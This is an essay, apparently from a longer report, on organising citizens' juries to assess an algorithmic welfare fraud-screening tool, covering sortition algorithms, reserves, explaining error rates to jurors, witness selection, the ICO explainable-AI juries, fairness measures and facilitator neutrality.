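A lottery for jurors usually has two stages. The organiser first invites thousands of randomly chosen people, then fills the seats by a second random draw from those who volunteer. Few people accept the invitation. When British Columbia recruited a citizens' assembly on its voting system in 2004, the government sent 23,034 letters and got 1,715 volunteers, about 7.4%. At that rate, 2,000 letters would produce a pool of about 150.

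The organiser needs a list of people to draw jurors from. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so the organiser of a national assembly has to divide the invitation letters among them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for doing this and tests them on data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition.

The welfare office already has a list of claimants who could fill the seats reserved for them, but an invitation from the body that can stop their payments is alarming. The office could post the letters on behalf of an independent organiser, with replies going only to the organiser. The letter should promise that taking part, or refusing to, will have no effect on a claim.

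The reply form should ask about conflicts of interest as well as the traits that the quotas cover. The organiser should exclude people who work for the vendor or on the tool, their close relatives, and anyone paid to campaign for or against it. People whom the tool has flagged should stay in the pool, because experience of its mistakes is a reason to take part. A court would not let the victim of a crime sit on the jury that tries it, but a citizens' jury recommends a policy. The organiser must screen for conflicts before the draw, because removing jurors afterwards upsets the quotas.

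The invitation should also state the fee, since people who can't afford to give up several days' pay will otherwise ignore it. The Biometrics Council paid its members for each workshop they attended. A welfare office also needs to make sure that the fee doesn't count as income and reduce a juror's benefit. The form can ask about childcare, transport, interpreters and disabilities. Jurors may need help with online meetings too. *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute's practical account, mentions that some members needed help using Zoom.

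### How the lottery meets its quotas

The pool of volunteers never mirrors the population. Graduates, for example, are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 80 of 120 volunteers have degrees, but the quota for a jury of 24 is 8 graduates. Each graduate then has a 10% chance of selection, and everyone else has a 40% chance. No fair procedure can remove this difference, because the quota creates it.

When a panel must meet several quotas at once, though, a careless procedure makes volunteers' chances of selection far more unequal than they need to be. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British recruiter of such panels, was then using. The method filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. On one real panel of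 20, chosen from 250 volunteers, the average chance was 8%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.17% or less because of their combination of traits.

Their own algorithm, Leximin, chooses among whole panels rather than individuals. It starts with a few panels that meet every quota and gives each a probability of being drawn, set to make the lowest chance of any volunteer being chosen as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it to the list and recalculates. When no further panel would help, it draws one from the list. For the panel of 20, Leximin raised the lowest chance to 4%. The lowest chance rose on all ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues tested.

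In a small example, six people volunteer for a jury of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Of the women, Ana and Bea are graduates and Cleo is not. Of the men, Dan is a graduate and Eli and Finn are not. Only five pairs meet both quotas.

| Possible jury | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Eli | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Ana and Finn | 0 | 1/5 |
| Bea and Eli | 0 | 1/5 |
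| Bea and Finn | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Cleo and Dan | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Lottery A gives all six volunteers a 1/3 chance of serving, which is what Leximin aims for. But it never uses two of the valid juries, including the one with Ana and Finn. Lottery B gives every valid jury the same chance, so Ana, Bea, Eli and Finn each have a 2/5 chance of serving, while Cleo and Dan each have a 1/5 chance.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, favour the principle behind lottery B, partly because it is easy to explain. Organisers draw a jury at random, check it against the quotas, and start again if it fails. Doing this literally would take far too long, so they designed a faster algorithm that gives the same result. It worked on 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried. Compared with methods like Leximin, it tended to produce panels with more varied combinations of traits, and was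 more likely to represent a trait fairly when the researchers left out its quota. Volunteers' chances of being selected were less equal, although a second version lets organisers set those chances in advance.

Either method suits a jury on an algorithm. Lottery B is more attractive if the organiser worries about groups without a quota, while Leximin is better if volunteers are likely to ask whether they all had a fair chance. The free website Panelot offers Leximin, and de Azevedo and Gölz have been adding their method to the site.

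Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. In the example with 120 volunteers, a graduate who claims to have no degree almost quadruples their chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that Leximin is especially vulnerable, because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. A rival method that limits high chances leaves many volunteers with no chance. Organisers can easily check age and address, and should also check claimant status if seats are reserved for claimants.

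### Drop-out and reserves

Some jurors will not turn up. If each of 24 jurors has a 10% chance of dropping out, there is a 92% chance of losing at least one. In Brussels, six of the 20 selected jurors missed the first session. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compares drop-out rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out disproportionately often. The researchers suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when they fall ill, childcare falls through or an employer calls them in. A jury selected to meet every quota can therefore fall short of several on the first morning, and the absent jurors are often the people the quotas were meant to include.

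Organisers prepare for jurors dropping out by appointing reserves, usually before they know who will leave. Some select a whole duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others recruit extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. Assos and colleagues propose estimating each juror's risk of dropping out from past panels, then picking the reserves who would best fill the likely gaps. In simulations that assumed the estimates were right, a reserve list half the size of the panel did as well as choosing replacements after the drop-outs were known. With the real drop-outs from three American assemblies, no method was best every time, and the risk estimates were poor for two of the three.

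A small jury will rarely have the data for this, but its organiser can still apply the basic idea. The most useful reserves have several hard-to-fill traits. A young claimant without a degree, for example, could help fill a gap in any of three quotas. Assos and colleagues acknowledge that picking reserves this way bypasses the lottery and gives some volunteers a better chance than others.

### Whether outsiders trust a lottery

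The evidence is weak that choosing a panel's members by lot makes the public trust it more, though supporters of sortition often expect this effect. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation*, found in a survey experiment that people considered a decision more legitimate when a mini-public had taken part than when citizens had no say, but no more legitimate than when the citizens involved had put themselves forward. Pow, in *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, varied how a panel's members were selected in an experiment in Northern Ireland and found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy, though individuals differed in their reactions.

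Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, gave 2,992 people different descriptions of a real Finnish citizens' jury that assessed the government's climate plans in 2021. Some read only that the jury had 33 members, while others read that its members represented the population as well as possible by age, gender, education and place of residence. The fuller description made no difference to overall trust, but it raised two of the six underlying measures: belief that the jury could represent diverse views and belief that it would influence decisions. That description didn't mention a lottery, so the experiment tested the appeal of a representative jury rather than of random selection.

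Reading one of the jury's recommendations, with its reasons, raised overall trust by only about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, though Himmelroos and colleagues call the effect very large. They had also chosen a recommendation that was easy to like, which was to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising other prices. A recommendation to investigate more claimants in one group than another might be less well received.

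Himmelroos and colleagues cite surveys in British Columbia and Northern Ireland in which people who thought a panel included "people like me" trusted it more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a welfare office would reassure claimants more by showing them that claimants sat on the jury than by explaining how the draw worked. The better argument for a lottery is that it stops the commissioner from choosing agreeable jurors, which matters even if nobody outside notices. Outsiders can check this only if the organiser publishes the quotas, the size of the pool, the selection method and the number of jurors who stayed to the end.

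## Presenting the system and its errors to jurors

Most jurors will arrive knowing nothing about the tool, so what they believe about it on the last day will come mainly from the briefing pack and the witnesses. For the welfare office's screening tool, they need answers to six questions:

- What is the tool for?
- What information about applicants does it use, and where does the office get it?
- What happens to the people it flags?
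- How many people in each group does it wrongly flag, and how many cases does it miss?
- How would the office choose applications without it?
- What does nobody know yet?

The harm comes after the tool flags an applicant, which is where a technical description of the tool would end. Jurors should therefore see the letter that a flagged applicant receives and learn how long an investigation takes, whether payments stop in the meantime, and how often objections succeed.

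It is easy to leave out what the office doesn't know about the tool's errors. The office finds out whether an application merited investigation only by investigating it, so it can't estimate how many cases it missed unless it has also checked a random sample of applications that the tool didn't flag. Error rates for small groups are also uncertain. If the tool flagged 4 of the 40 blameless disabled applicants in a trial, its false positive rate for them was 10%, but the rate among a much larger number of such applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. Jurors who see only the 10% will think the office knows the rate more precisely than it does.

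### Organising the briefing pack

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, tested a pack that organisers could copy. It described an algorithm for estimating job-seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment agency put on hold in 2021 without using it on live cases. The pack had 36 sheets of paper, each with one question and a short answer. The sheets were divided equally among four topics: the data, the system's workings, its use by staff, and its context, including its purpose and who was responsible for it. Readers started with four basic sheets and an overview of the rest, and could ask for more detail on whatever interested them. One question was "What chance would the system calculate for me?", which gives a juror who has never been unemployed a reason to care.

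The researchers gave the pack to 43 people with no technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups of three to five. All of them answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could correct the data about him, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.

People working alone did better than people in groups, averaging about 3.2 correct answers compared with 2.2. They read more of the sheets and often calculated Harald's exact score, while every group guessed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those working alone had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, and 11 of the 12 had degrees, compared with about half of those in groups. But a group made up mostly of graduates also failed to work out the score, so education probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

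Group members explained the sheets to each other and compared interpretations, which people working alone said they missed. One group of job trainers and their colleagues, who knew each other well, answered all four questions correctly. The two groups of job-seekers had more trouble. One member said "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the meaning. A welfare jury will include people in the same position, so its organiser should test the pack on claimants before printing it. Jurors should also have quiet time to read before discussion.

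Asking jurors whether they have understood is a poor test of their understanding. After using the pack, 12 of the 43 participants rated their understanding higher than before, 11 rated it lower and 20 gave the same rating, although many said aloud that they had learned something. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people judge their understanding against the information available, so learning how much there is to know can lower their rating. The organiser would learn more from asking a few factual questions, like those about Harald.

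### Showing errors as counts of people

A juror who hears that the tool has "a 10% false positive rate" may conclude that one flagged applicant in ten is blameless. In the second group of the report's running example, 90 of the 160 flagged applicants are blameless. Giving jurors counts makes this mistake less likely: "Of 1,000 applicants, 900 have done nothing that merits investigation. The tool flags 90 of them and leaves 810 alone. Of the other 100, it flags 70 and misses 30."

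Engineers usually put these four numbers in a table called a confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the system predicted and what turned out to be true. To find out why lay readers struggle with it, Shen, Jin and colleagues interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 for *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020). The terms confused people, and they couldn't tell whether to read the table across or down. The researchers then tested alternatives online with 483 people, using real data on software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Plain descriptions, such as "labelled high risk but did not reoffend", were the only change that significantly improved understanding. Among the diagrams, flow charts helped most with factual questions, probably because they show where to start reading.

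*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) combined a flow chart with a bar chart and found that people could compare two systems more easily when they also saw the total numbers of actual and predicted cases.

The same layout can compare the tool with an alternative. The simplest is a lottery that selects as many people from each group for investigation as the tool does.

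| | First group, tool | First group, lottery | Second group, tool | Second group, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 220 | 220 | 160 | 160 |
| Cases that merited it | 140 | 44 | 70 | 16 |
| Blameless people | 80 | 176 | 90 | 144 |
| Cases missed | 60 | 156 | 30 | 84 |

A vendor would like this table because it makes the tool look excellent. If the office now relies on caseworkers, jurors also need a column showing the caseworkers' results, taken from old files. Experienced staff might do nearly as well as the tool, or worse than the lottery for one of the groups.

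Both kinds of error should be equally prominent, because different people care about different ones. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) points out that officials using software to predict reoffending may care most about its accuracy, while defendants may care more about false positives. A chart that highlights only the money recovered, or only the people wrongly accused, favours one group's concerns over another's.

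Jurors can also learn by changing a system's settings themselves. For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built a simple program that maps crime hotspots in Milwaukee and gave it to 39 residents, 14 technical experts and 7 police officers. Residents and technical experts tended to try different settings and produce different maps. The residents learned that a hotspot was an estimate that depended on someone's choices, and they questioned the purpose of mapping crime at all. The officers often accepted the first map they saw. Seven officers are too few to support any conclusion about police in general, but the residents' experience is encouraging. A welfare jury could use a slider to change the score at which the tool flags an application and watch the counts for each group change.

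### Choosing witnesses

A jury on the welfare tool needs both neutral witnesses and advocates. A statistician could explain the errors and a lawyer could explain the law, while a fraud investigator could argue for the tool and an adviser from a claimants' charity could argue against it. Jurors should also hear from someone whom the tool or a caseworker has wrongly singled out.

People with direct experience of a system can reveal problems that are not apparent from its stated goal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Its goal seemed sound because it took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life a transplant would probably give them. The experience of people on the waiting list suggested that it did not treat demographic groups fairly, and a public consultation followed.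 According to David Robinson, a scholar who studied the process, experts, patients and advocates together remade the algorithm and made the allocation fairer. The consultation was much larger than a jury, but a witness can give jurors the same kind of evidence that the patients provided.

But one moving story can outweigh a table of numbers. Jurors will remember a claimant who lost a home after a false accusation longer than the 70 cases the tool rightly flagged. This is no reason to leave the claimant out. The organiser can ask the statistician to tell jurors how common such an experience is, and also look for a witness who has suffered under the present method.

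A list of witnesses can look balanced and still favour one side. If the vendor, the head of the fraud department and a caseworker all speak for the tool and one charity worker speaks against it, jurors may take the three-to-one ratio as a sign of what informed people think. A confident speaker with good slides can have a similar effect. The organiser can let each side choose its own advocate, give both the same amount of time, and show each the other's slides in advance. Jurors should be able to call one more witness if they feel something is missing.

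Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, describe a cheaper approach, a one-day jury they held in 2019 with 12 people on what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Two of the three organisers, one from a university and one from the BBC's research department, were the only expert witnesses. Each spoke for 20 minutes and answered questions for 15, and both tried to present a range of views. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' backgrounds influenced the jurors' conclusions, but argue that any other experts would have influenced them too. That is true, but jurors who hear only one expert on each subject have to trust that the summary is fair, while hearing two experts disagree can show them which claims are matters of opinion.

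### The Manchester and Coventry juries

The two juries of February 2019 show how much a system's presentation can matter. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, commissioned them with a research centre for patient safety in Manchester. The ICO was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The Coventry jury met from 18 to 22 February and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March, according to the Jefferson Center.

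Advertisements, mostly on a job website, attracted 451 applicants. The organisers chose 18 for each jury to match the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched jurors' views on automated decisions to those in the RSA's national survey, so that neither jury would start out unusually friendly or hostile to AI. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses. An oversight panel of three people with no stake in the result checked the scenarios, slides and questionnaires for bias.

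The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes the evidence jurors heard. On the first two days, one neutral witness explained the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for prioritising accuracy, and Alan Winfield for prioritising explanations. The jurors spent the third and fourth days on four imaginary cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders the police should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting. For each case, they watched a video of someone with relevant experience and heard a computer scientist, Allan Tucker, describe the explanations each system could provide. They discussed the advantages and disadvantages in small groups, then voted anonymously and listed up to three reasons for their vote.

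The choice was always among the same three systems. System A followed explicit rules, so a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish, but it was right only 75% of the time. System B was a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. It was 85% accurate, and its operators could tell which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning and was 95% accurate, but gave no explanation. van der Veer and colleagues give the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

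| | System A (explicit rules) | System B (random forest) | System C (deep learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Some jurors who chose System C still valued explanations. In the kidney case, 13 jurors said that it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive one, but only three voted for a system that would provide it. At least ten therefore valued an explanation but gave it up for accuracy. A survey question about only whether explanations matter would not have revealed this trade-off.

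Jurors used the word "fair" in several ways. In the stroke case it mostly meant equal access, since a machine can make a diagnosis at night when no specialist is on duty. Some thought System C the fairest for kidneys because it would consider only how well an organ suited a patient. One juror, chosen for having no expertise in the subject, disagreed, arguing that the data would favour people who were already fairly healthy. Patients have to be well enough to receive a kidney, so there is little information about how sicker people would have done.

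Bias worried jurors more in the other two cases, recruitment and criminal justice, where they thought the data more subjective. One Manchester juror feared that a recruitment system would learn from past hiring to look for "high flyers" and overlook honesty. Many wanted explanations so that people could spot bias, challenge a decision or do better next time. The argument was most heated over criminal justice, where some doubted that any software could judge whether a person would reoffend. According to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a page from the Manchester health research centre HERC, jurors argued that this case required explanations to prove that there was no bias. But others hoped that a machine would correct the biases of police officers and recruiters.

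The votes depend heavily on the accuracy figures, which the organisers invented. Over 1,000 decisions, moving from System A to System C would prevent 200 errors. The size of that gap helps explain why nobody wanted System A to diagnose strokes. If the figures had been 93% and 95%, the change would have prevented only 20 errors, and the votes might have been different. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whom the errors affect. In 1,000 criminal cases, System C's 50 errors could be wrongly refusing people rehabilitation or offering it to people who then reoffend, and they could mostly affect one ethnic group.

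The ICO acknowledged other weaknesses. The materials may have overemphasised accuracy and left out how reliably such systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the questions encouraged jurors to think like the majority, who receive a correct decision. When the ICO presented the results to people working with AI in business and government, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if asked to imagine being the misdiagnosed patient.

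The witnesses also differed between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. No rejected applicant or offender spoke. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation because it may have influenced how jurors made the trade-off. A rejected applicant would probably have asked for more explanation, so better-matched witnesses might have widened the contrast with medicine. Recruitment may already have felt personal to many jurors, as 32 of the 36 had come through the job website.

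### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

In 2019, the organisers knew that some experts already considered the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one. They kept the choice because they wanted to learn how much jurors valued explanations, and they could not have learned this by presenting a system that offered both.

According to *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020), many researchers see a built-in tension between accuracy and explainability, because the most complex models are the hardest for people to follow. Others think engineers can avoid it by designing a readable model from the start, building a simpler model that approximates the complex one, or testing the system's behaviour from outside. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) argued that complex models can capture complicated patterns more accurately, but that some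 medical decisions don't involve such patterns, so a simple model does about as well. Participants in the ICO's meetings with people from industry and government thought cost was a bigger obstacle to explanations than technical difficulty.

The trade-off should therefore be measured for each system rather than assumed. The welfare office could ask its vendor to build a simple scoring rule from the same data, then test it and the complex system on the same past applications. If the simple rule flags 95 blameless people and the complex system flags 90, jurors can decide whether giving everyone an explanation is worth five more needless investigations. If the two do equally well, the office can use the simple rule and explain its decisions without making more errors.

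Jurors may also want something that neither option offers. Woodruff and her co-authors, mostly from Google and the research firm Ipsos, held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They borrowed the three-system format and exaggerated some of the trade-offs, but some of their systems offered an appeal or human oversight instead of an explanation. Participants thought that AI was good at mechanical tasks and bad at morally complex judgments. They valued what Woodruff calls negotiability, the chance to get around the formal criteria when a case doesn't fit them. For example, an applicant who missed a deadline while in hospital needs an official who can make an exception rather than an explanation of how the tool weighs missed deadlines.

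### Letting jurors choose a measure of fairness

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people can choose between technical measures of fairness if someone explains them. The researchers recruited 18 people with no background in AI, aged 18 to 47, and gave them a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In an hour-long session with a researcher, each person used an interactive display that explained eight measures, then ranked their top three and set limits on how much unfairness they would accept. They then met for another hour in three teams of six, though one person missed the meeting. The researchers deliberately put people with different preferences in each team and asked each team for a unanimous choice.

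Three measures were far more popular than the others. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which compares people from different groups who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job, and checks whether equal shares get a good rating. Six favoured counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a person's rating would stay the same if only their age, gender or status as a foreign worker changed. Five favoured consistency, which checks whether similar applicants get similar ratings. (Two people couldn't choose between the last two and are counted for both.)

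No participant put equal false positive rates or equal precision first, although these are the two measures that conflict in the welfare example. A charge that offers jurors only those two may leave out the kind of fairness they care about most. The study was small and about loans, so a welfare jury might choose differently. Even so, the jury's organiser should at least ask jurors what they mean by fairness before showing them a list of measures.

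The popular measures have weaknesses that a witness should point out. A tool that doesn't use nationality will pass a test that changes only nationality, even if it relies on postcodes and flags far more people in immigrant neighbourhoods. Conditional statistical parity can also hide bias. One participant objected that age can influence a person's credit history and employment. If it does, comparing only people with similar histories removes part of the difference between age groups that the measure is supposed to detect. Five participants worried that consistency requires someone to decide what counts as "similar".

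Only two participants insisted on no gap between groups. On average, participants would accept a gap of about nine percentage points. The welfare tool would meet that standard on false positives, where there is no gap, but not on precision, where the gap is about 20 points.

The three teams negotiated in different ways. The first team voted to eliminate the least popular measures, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Its members settled on conditional statistical parity for checking the whole system and counterfactual fairness for reviewing a person's case after a complaint. In the second team, everyone presented their choices, nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually combined three measures. Two people dominated the third team's debate, which ended with counterfactual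 fairness ranked first and conditional statistical parity second.

Luo and colleagues show that people without training can discuss these measures seriously, though eight of the 18 found the display mentally demanding. The agreements are less impressive than they look, because every team kept more than one measure and nobody had to say which to give up if a model couldn't satisfy them all. If a jury met for several days, an analyst could take the measures the jurors chose and adjust the tool overnight to produce a version that satisfies each one. The next morning, the analyst could show the jurors how many people in each group each version would wrongly flag and how many cases it would miss.

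## Keeping facilitators neutral

A facilitator decides who speaks next, when to move on and what goes on the flip chart. Over four days, hundreds of these small decisions could push a jury on the welfare tool towards one verdict without anyone stating a view. Organisers usually promise a neutral facilitator, as Microsoft does for its community jury, but "neutral" can mean three different things.

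### Three meanings of neutrality

A facilitator can be neutral by giving no opinion, by treating every person and idea equally, or by having no stake in the result. Someone can meet one of these standards and fail another. A manager from the welfare office might give no opinion on the tool but need it to go ahead to meet a savings target. A freelance facilitator with no connection to the office might make it obvious that they think benefit fraud is rampant.

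Facilitators who give no opinion can find it harder to treat both sides equally. In *Facilitating design*, Wróbel, Lomberg and Cash (2021) describe this problem using two terms from mediation research. Impartiality is freedom from bias and judgement. Equidistance means temporarily supporting one side so that it can put its case as fully as the other. To give that support, a facilitator has to judge which side needs it, and the other side may see it as favouritism.

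Suppose two claimants at a table of six have said nothing for half an hour while a retired accountant explains how much money the tool will save. If the facilitator doesn't intervene, the accountant's view will dominate. If the facilitator asks the claimants what they think, the accountant may suspect that somebody wants a counter-argument. Correcting factual mistakes can also favor one side. For example, correcting the usual misreading of the false positive rate helps the tool's opponents. The best solution is probably to call back the statistician, so that the correction comes from a witness both sides have questioned.

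Choosing facilitators with no stake in the benefits system also has a drawback, because they often know little about it. A facilitator who has never claimed a benefit may write down "applicants can phone the office" without noticing that the claimants at the table are laughing at the idea. Someone from a claimants' charity would notice, but would probably also have a view on the tool.

For a jury on an algorithm, I would be strictest about keeping facilitators from sharing opinions, because they never need to give one on the charge. Facilitators should treat jurors equally by giving them an equal chance to speak, which sometimes means intervening.

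### Steering without stating a view

Most of a facilitator's influence comes from routine tasks, and a facilitator can steer a jury through any of them, often by accident.

| Task | How it could steer a jury on the welfare tool |
|---|---|
| Summarising | A juror says that nobody should lose their rent money because of a computer, and the facilitator writes "improve letters to claimants" |
| Ordering the agenda | The jury spends all morning on the money recovered and reaches the wrongly flagged applicants ten minutes before lunch |
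| Keeping time | A fluent speaker gets to finish, while a hesitant one has to stop after exactly two minutes |
| Ruling questions out | The facilitator says that whether to use software at all is a matter for another day |
| Asking follow-up questions | Critics of the tool have to propose a solution, while its supporters only have to agree |
| Reacting | The facilitator nods at some remarks and looks at the clock during others |

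Facilitators do the most damage when they rule questions out, because this can remove a possible verdict. The facilitators in Brussels ruled questions out on the researchers' instructions. A simple precaution is to write every excluded question on a sheet that stays on the wall, and then print the list in the jury's report with the commissioner's reply.

Summaries are harder to police because they seem helpful to the group. Whoever tidies up a juror's spoken remarks chooses the words that reach the commissioner. Before moving on, the facilitator should ask the speaker whether the words on the chart are right. In the example above, this would have given the juror a chance to say that their point was not about the letters.

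### The Yale experiment

The clearest evidence that a facilitator's opinion can change votes comes from a 2007 experiment at Yale University, described in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013). In the experiment, 107 students on a politics course voted on how they would be assessed. They chose first between writing three short papers or one short and one long, and then between sitting one exam on the whole course or a midterm and a shorter final. The majority's choice was binding on the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They discussed each question for 15 minutes in groups of about five, then voted by secret ballot.

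A graduate student moderated each group, using a randomly assigned script. Some scripts were neutral. The others gave the moderator three short statements in favour of one option, one each for the beginning, middle and end of the discussion. Moderators with these scripts could also nod when students agreed with the script and shake their heads when they didn't. The statements were mild. One was that three papers require three separate ideas, and that ideas are the hardest part.

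| Share voting for the more popular option | Neutral moderator | Moderator backed the popular option | Moderator backed the unpopular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83% | 97% | 63% |
| Exams | 94% | 100% | 74% |

Moderators who backed the unpopular option shifted the vote toward it by about 20 percentage points both times. The option still lost, but it might have won a closer contest. On a jury of 24, 20 points is about five votes, enough to turn a 14–10 majority for the tool into a 15–9 majority against it.

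Moderators who backed the popular option seem to have had less influence, but this is partly a ceiling effect. When 83% of students already favour three short papers, a moderator can add at most 17 points, and in the vote on exams the most a moderator could add was six. The experiment therefore can't show whether it is easier to push people against the majority than with it. Similarly, if a jury's facilitator leaned towards the eventual winner and seems to have made no difference, the reason may be that there were few votes left to gain.

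The design also can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the arguments that came with it. Students may have deferred to the moderator, or they may have found the arguments convincing. In a jury, a witness on the other side could answer the arguments, but the only remedy for deference is for facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves.

The exact figures are less certain than they look, because Spada and Vreeland gave each script to a whole group but analysed the students as 107 separate cases. Members of a group influence each other, so the evidence is closer to 24 cases than 107. It is also hard to know how far the results apply elsewhere. Undergraduates may be easy to persuade, especially by graduate students. But these students understood the subject and cared about it, which usually makes people harder to persuade. Most welfare jurors, by contrast,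 will only just have learned what a false positive is. Spada and Vreeland suspect that their experiment understates what happens in real meetings, where nobody limits a moderator to three statements. At budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada saw moderators interrupt and shout at participants, and warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

The moderators with opinionated scripts complained that the script paralysed them and kept them from having any influence. The votes suggest that they did have influence, so a facilitator's belief that they didn't influence a jury is poor evidence that they didn't.

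The other finding concerns a rule for taking turns. In some groups, also chosen at random, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and each turn had a time limit. This rule raised support for the unpopular option in the vote on papers by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no clear effect on the vote on exams, perhaps because hardly anyone held the minority view. The rule may have moved nearly as many votes as an open endorsement. Most people would still call it fair, which suggests that neutrality can't mean having no effect on the verdict.

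### Other evidence on facilitators

The United Nations Development Programme organised a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, with moderators selected by lot from civil society leaders and public officials. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) used the meetings to study how much the moderator mattered, in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions, according to Spada and Vreeland, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences. Knowing who ran a meeting would therefore help a good deal in predicting its conclusions, but this doesn't mean that moderators decided a third of the issues.

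The researchers recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced the moderators instead. Humphreys and his co-authors thought this unlikely, because the moderators would then have to be very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

Some studies have found no such effect. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues brought together a representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. The discussions changed people's opinions, but the researchers found no sign that facilitators were responsible. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues that compared active moderators with passive ones. None of the moderators gave opinions, and participants' views on policy didn't reliably differ between the two groups. Together, the studies suggest that facilitators have the most influence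 when they have views of their own and are free to show them, both of which an organiser can do something about.

A facilitator's opinions may also affect how much group members trust each other. Wróbel and her co-authors asked 12 teams of four design students to redesign a toothbrush and a nail clipper. For one product, the facilitator made everyone present their ideas in turn and offered opinions on them. For the other, the facilitator let the team talk freely and gave no opinions. The 42 students in the analysis trusted their teammates slightly more when the facilitator held back, with median scores of 6.08 versus 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the facilitator and their confidence in the team hardly changed.

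The experiment varied two things at once, so the extra trust could have come from the free discussion rather than from the lack of opinions. The fairness ratings are more relevant to juries. The students noticed the difference between the two styles but rated them almost equally fair (5.88 with opinions and 6.00 without). People may not object to a facilitator who gives opinions, even though the Yale experiment suggests that such a facilitator can change their votes.

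In Magdeburg, Germany, researchers and city officials compared three styles of facilitation by asking three groups of residents how to make the city centre better for pedestrians. The first group, of five people, had only written instructions. The second, of seven, had a facilitator who mixed individual work, small groups and general discussion. The third, of five, used "dynamic facilitation", in which participants sat in a row facing the facilitator and spoke to her one at a time, for as long as they liked, while she wrote down their points.

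The first group had no facilitator, and its members still did not participate equally. A man proposed how to organise the work and took 31% of the speaking time. After he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting, others gave a woman the job of taking notes. But neither facilitator in the other two groups made speaking time noticeably more equal, and in all three groups the two people who spoke least were women.

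People in the dynamic group interrupted least and reported hearing the widest range of views, but they found it slightly harder to contribute ideas than people in the other groups did. People in the mixed group were the most satisfied with the outcome and the most willing to work with others on improving the city. There were only 17 participants, so any of these differences could be due to who was in each group. Still, a jury choosing between two kinds of error needs to hear disagreement, and the friendliest format may not be the best way to bring it out.

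The dynamic facilitator also often asked for a solution when someone raised a concern. This is helpful when the problem is a dangerous crossing, but it would be risky on a welfare jury. A juror who thinks the office shouldn't score claimants at all has no improvement to suggest, and the question makes that objection sound incomplete.

### Testing the safeguards

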